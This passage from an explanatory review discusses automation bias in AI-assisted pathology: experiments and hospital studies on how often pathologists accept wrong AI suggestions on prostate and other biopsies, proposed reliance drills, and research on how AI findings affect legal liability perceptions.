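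Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues also explain why their experiment couldn't test the effect of training. They would have had to show the pathologists the same slides again after feedback, and with so few misread slides, the pathologists might have remembered the answers. A proper test would need new slides for each round. The team would also like to follow pathologists from early training into their first years of independent practice.

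Telling people about AI's limits does not seem to be enough. The readers in the French study had a video tutorial and a written guide, which Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues conclude were insufficient for the less experienced. In the mitosis experiment, a permanent message on the screen told participants to rely on their own judgment, yet they gave up correct answers in about a quarter of the cases in which the AI was wrong. Neither experiment had a group without the instructions, so the instructions may still have prevented some mistakes. Information about the algorithm made no significant difference in the prostate experiment by Meyer and colleagues, but the advice there was apparently always right.

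In the second mammography experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, radiologists watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its pitfalls, or both before rating the mammograms, while a comparison group watched no video. The videos had little effect on how much the AI's suggestions influenced the radiologists. But a short video is a weak form of training, and practice with real mistakes might work better.

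*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes drills that give users practice at catching AI errors and measure the effect of that practice. An organization deliberately makes an AI system's output worse, for example by editing its answers, and checks whether users still follow it on problems they could solve better alone. A pathology laboratory could do this with archived slides. Using current patients' slides would be more realistic, but someone would have to catch every planted error before the report went out.

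Drills take up pathologists' time, and too many planted errors could make them distrust a good program. In the lung cancer trial, the AI was wrong in 2.3% of readings. Pathologists trained on a set in which half of the suggestions were wrong might start to reject many of the AI's correct suggestions. A laboratory would therefore need to include plenty of correct suggestions in its drills and count how often pathologists rejected those as well.

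## Wrong suggestions in routine diagnosis: evidence from 2025 and 2026

The rates from the experiments don't apply directly to hospital work, where the software may be wrong less often and pathologists have more evidence to check it against. A Dutch study and a British study recorded how often pathologists changed prostate diagnoses after seeing AI output on real patients' biopsies. Neither had an independent reference diagnosis, so we can't tell how many of the changes were mistakes.

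### What differs in a hospital

The tumor cell percentage experiment, which produced the 7% rate, differed from routine work in at least five ways. The effects in the last column are guesses because nobody has measured them.

| In the experiment | In a hospital | Likely effect on how readily pathologists accept a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| No patient history | History, scans, earlier biopsies and extra stains | Lower, because other evidence can contradict the AI |
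| A single small image patch | Whole slides, often many per patient | Unclear, because there is more tissue to check but less time for each area |
| No consequences for patients | A wrong report can change treatment | Lower if pathologists take more care, higher if they fear contradicting the AI |
| A ten-second countdown on half of the images | A day's caseload | Unclear, because pathologists can save time for hard cases but also get tired |
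| A model that made many errors on some images and was very accurate on only about half | Often a more accurate product | Higher, if pathologists come to trust it |

Other experiments have similar limits. Bernstein and colleagues note that their radiologists often read the chest X-rays on research or administrative days, when they were probably less tired than on a clinical shift.

### Two rates to multiply

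The number of new mistakes depends on how often the AI is wrong and how often pathologists accept its errors:

new mistakes per 1,000 cases = 1,000 × AI's error rate × share of its errors that pathologists accept

"Accept" here means giving up a diagnosis they would have got right alone. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Invented example | Wrong suggestions per 1,000 cases | Share accepted | New mistakes per 1,000 cases |
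|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| Hospital, equally watchful pathologists | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| Hospital, less watchful pathologists | 20 | 30% | 6 |

In this example, the hospital has far fewer new mistakes than the experiment even if its pathologists are three times as likely to accept a wrong suggestion. Twenty wrong suggestions per 1,000 cases can lead to at most 20 new mistakes.

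The error rate also depends on the software's task. Saraf, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, tested a prostate program on 150 slides with reference answers from two specialists. It flagged all 109 slides with cancer and wrongly flagged three of the 41 benign ones, an error rate of 2%. But its grade group differed from the specialists' on 52 of the 109 cancers, or 48%.

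If one in ten wrong suggestions led pathologists to give up a correct answer, this program would cause two new mistakes per 1,000 slides about whether cancer is present and 48 per 1,000 cancers about the grade. Many of the grading mistakes would be debatable. More than a third of the cancers were in the highest grade group, so the error rates may differ in a laboratory with a different mix of grades. Several of the researchers work for the company that developed the program.

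### Rare errors may be harder to catch

The two rates in the formula probably affect each other. A pathologist who checks 50 suggestions and finds them all correct has less reason to check the next one carefully.

The evidence for this comes from outside pathology. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, had people watch a simulated aircraft display for failures while they flew manually. Realistic levels of automation reliability severely impaired their monitoring, which got worse as they gained experience with highly reliable systems. People who trusted the automation more monitored it less well.

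None of the pathology experiments described so far tested this by giving comparable groups the same task with different AI error rates. The AI in the lung cancer trial by Guo and colleagues was seldom wrong, but no comparison group saw more errors, so the trial can't show whether the low error rate made the pathologists less watchful. Cytologists, who examine loose cells rather than tissue, miss more abnormal cells when abnormalities are rare. This suggests that experts are more likely to miss things that are rare, but the evidence is about rare disease rather than rare software errors.

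Testing the idea at realistic error rates would take many readings. At a 2% error rate, researchers need 5,000 readings to collect 100 responses to wrong suggestions, compared with 500 at a 20% error rate. They could give two groups the same few slides with the same planted errors, and vary between them how often the AI is wrong on the other slides.

### Changed grades in two Dutch hospitals

Both hospital studies used Paige Prostate, a commercial program that marks suspicious tissue and suggests a grade group. In *Influence of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Gleason Grading and Prostate Cancer Detection* (2026), three prostate specialists assessed biopsies from 130 consecutive cases between January and June 2025. One of them read each biopsy entry first without the AI's output and then with it.

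The grade group changed in 30 of the 182 entries with tumor (16.5%), by one step in 24 and by two steps in six. Eleven of the changes were between grade groups 1 and 2, a difference the researchers consider clinically relevant. In 279 of 283 entries, there was agreement on whether a tumor was present. The specialists also became more confident in their grading.

The study used each specialist's own unaided reading as the reference answer. By that standard, every changed grade would count as a mistake, even if the change corrected an error. The researchers don't treat the changes as mistakes, and suggest that AI may make patient management more accurate. Their comparison doesn't support that conclusion either, because it shows only that specialists changed some grades, whether because of the AI or because they looked a second time.

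An expert panel could help determine whether the changes were improvements by grading the 30 entries without knowing which grade came first. If the panel agreed more often with the unaided grades, the changes would have done more harm than good.

### Articulate Pro: changed diagnoses in British hospitals

*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* describes Articulate Pro, a study in three English hospitals. In one stage, which covered 386 cases at two of the hospitals, pathologists completed and locked a report before they saw the AI's output. If the output differed from the report in a way that counted as important under the protocol, the pathologist had to order an extra stain or ask a colleague for a second opinion.

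The AI and the pathologist gave different grade groups in 114 of 281 cancers (41%). The final report differed from the locked report in 21 of the 386 cases (5.4%), and 19 of those changes were to the grade. The published list of changed cases compares each final grade with the AI's.

| Change from the first grade to the final one | Cases |
|---|---|
| To the AI's grade | 9 |
| Toward the AI's grade, but not as far | 4 |
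| Past the AI's grade | 3 |
| Away from the AI's grade | 2 |
| Changed although the AI had agreed with the first grade | 1 |

The pathologists adopted the AI's grade in only nine of the 114 disagreements (8%). In 18 of the 19 changes, the final grade was the second pathologist's. The AI seems to have mainly prompted pathologists to ask a colleague. The AI may still have influenced the colleague, who could see both its grade and the first pathologist's.

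One of the other two changes was from benign to low-grade cancer, and the other was from benign to suspicious for cancer. The absence of an AI flag did not lead any pathologist in this stage to withdraw a diagnosis of cancer or suspicious tissue.

These results are reassuring about a workflow with a locked first report and a compulsory check, but they are weaker evidence about laboratories that show the AI's output from the start. Even the locked reports were not entirely independent of the AI. In the case later rediagnosed as low-grade cancer, the pathologist had noticed the suspicious spot and considered ordering a stain, but waited because the AI's review was coming.

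The study also cannot show whether any of the 21 changes was for the worse. It used the final report, written after the pathologist had seen the AI's output, as the reference answer, so every change counts as an improvement. Hospital boards judged that five of the changes could have affected the patient's care, but they did not assess whether the changes were correct. In one of the five, the pathologist raised the grade from 2 to 3 after the AI had suggested 4. Doctors no longer offered monitoring, and the patient had his prostate removed. If the first grade was right, this is the kind of harm automation bias could cause, but the study doesn't indicate which grade was right.

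### When the AI was visible from the start

In a later stage of Articulate Pro, pathologists could consult the AI at any point while reporting 604 cases. Because they recorded no separate first judgment, nobody can count negative consultations. The pattern of diagnoses and grades did not differ significantly from that of earlier patients whose biopsies were read without AI. That makes a large shift in one direction unlikely, but mistakes in opposite directions would cancel out.

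The AI's apparent error rate is also hard to interpret. Its classification of cases as suspicious or not differed from the final report in 33 of 386 cases (8.5%) in the stage with locked reports, and in 19 of 604 (3.1%) when pathologists could see the AI's output from the start. If a pathologist accepts a wrong output, the final report agrees with it and the study counts the AI as correct, so automation bias would make the software look more accurate.

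Pathologists accepting false alarms probably isn't the main reason for the drop. If they had begun to accept many, they would have reported fewer cases as benign, but the benign share rose from 17% to 21%. The researchers point to the small number of benign cases and to a vaguely defined category of suspicious tissue, which accounted for most of the cancers or suspicious areas the AI appeared to miss.

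Pathologists also ordered fewer extra stains once they had the AI. The share of cases in which they ordered one fell from 39% to 24% at one hospital, from 26% to 14% at another and from 40% to 21% at the third. The researchers attribute the drop to greater certainty, and ordering fewer stains saves time and money. But a stain is one of the main ways to check the AI's output. A later review of those cases could establish whether the pathologists skipped only unnecessary stains.

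The risk may be greatest when the AI flags nothing. In a survey at the end of the study, all eight pathologists who responded said that, for most cases, they were confident an unflagged result would prove benign. They ranked support for a benign diagnosis as the AI's most useful function. Yet in the stage with locked reports, the final report classified nine of the 54 unflagged cases as suspicious and two as cancer. The researchers recommend that pathologists keep examining all the tissue on every slide.

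The pathologists were less sure about grading. Three of the eight worried that the AI might influence their grades, three did not, and two were neutral.

### Fear of lawsuits

Legal risk could give doctors another reason to follow AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios article from November, describes experiments in which mock jurors judged radiologists who had missed a disease. Michael Bernstein, who also led the chest X-ray experiment, led the main study, which appeared in NEJM AI in June 2025 and did not concern pathologists.

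According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public read about two invented lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed chest abnormality. Versions of the lawsuits differed in what the AI had found. The table shows the results for the brain bleed.

| What jurors learned about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
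|---|---|
| No mention of AI | More than 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It found the bleed | 72.9% |

The second row is closest to automation bias, because the radiologist and the AI made the same mistake. Jurors in that case were slightly more lenient toward the radiologist than when they read nothing about AI. They were even more lenient when they learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong, and the share siding with the patient fell to a third.

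A doctor who wanted to avoid lawsuits would therefore have reason to act on whatever the AI flags, including its false alarms. Bernstein told Bettelheim that doctors might order unnecessary scans and examinations as a result. The study measured only what jurors thought, so it doesn't show how doctors behave. It also didn't cover a patient who sues over treatment for a disease that the AI wrongly reported.

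The best evidence of an effect on doctors is still the chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, in which radiologists raised slightly more false alarms when they believed the AI's results would stay in the patient's file. The radiologists knew that no real lawsuit could follow, so they may have felt less pressure than they would in practice.

Legal risk could plausibly affect whether pathologists follow AI, but this remains a hypothesis. It is plausible because some pathologists already say that worry about lawsuits pushes them toward more severe diagnoses of pigmented skin lesions. If the same worry influenced their use of AI, they would probably accept more false cancer alarms, but they might be no more likely than before to accept a wrong all-clear.

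How doctors use the software may also affect how jurors see them. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up with 282 participants. Jurors were less likely to side against a radiologist who had read the scan twice than against one who had read it once, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The follow-up did not test whether a second reading makes doctors more willing to overrule a wrong suggestion.
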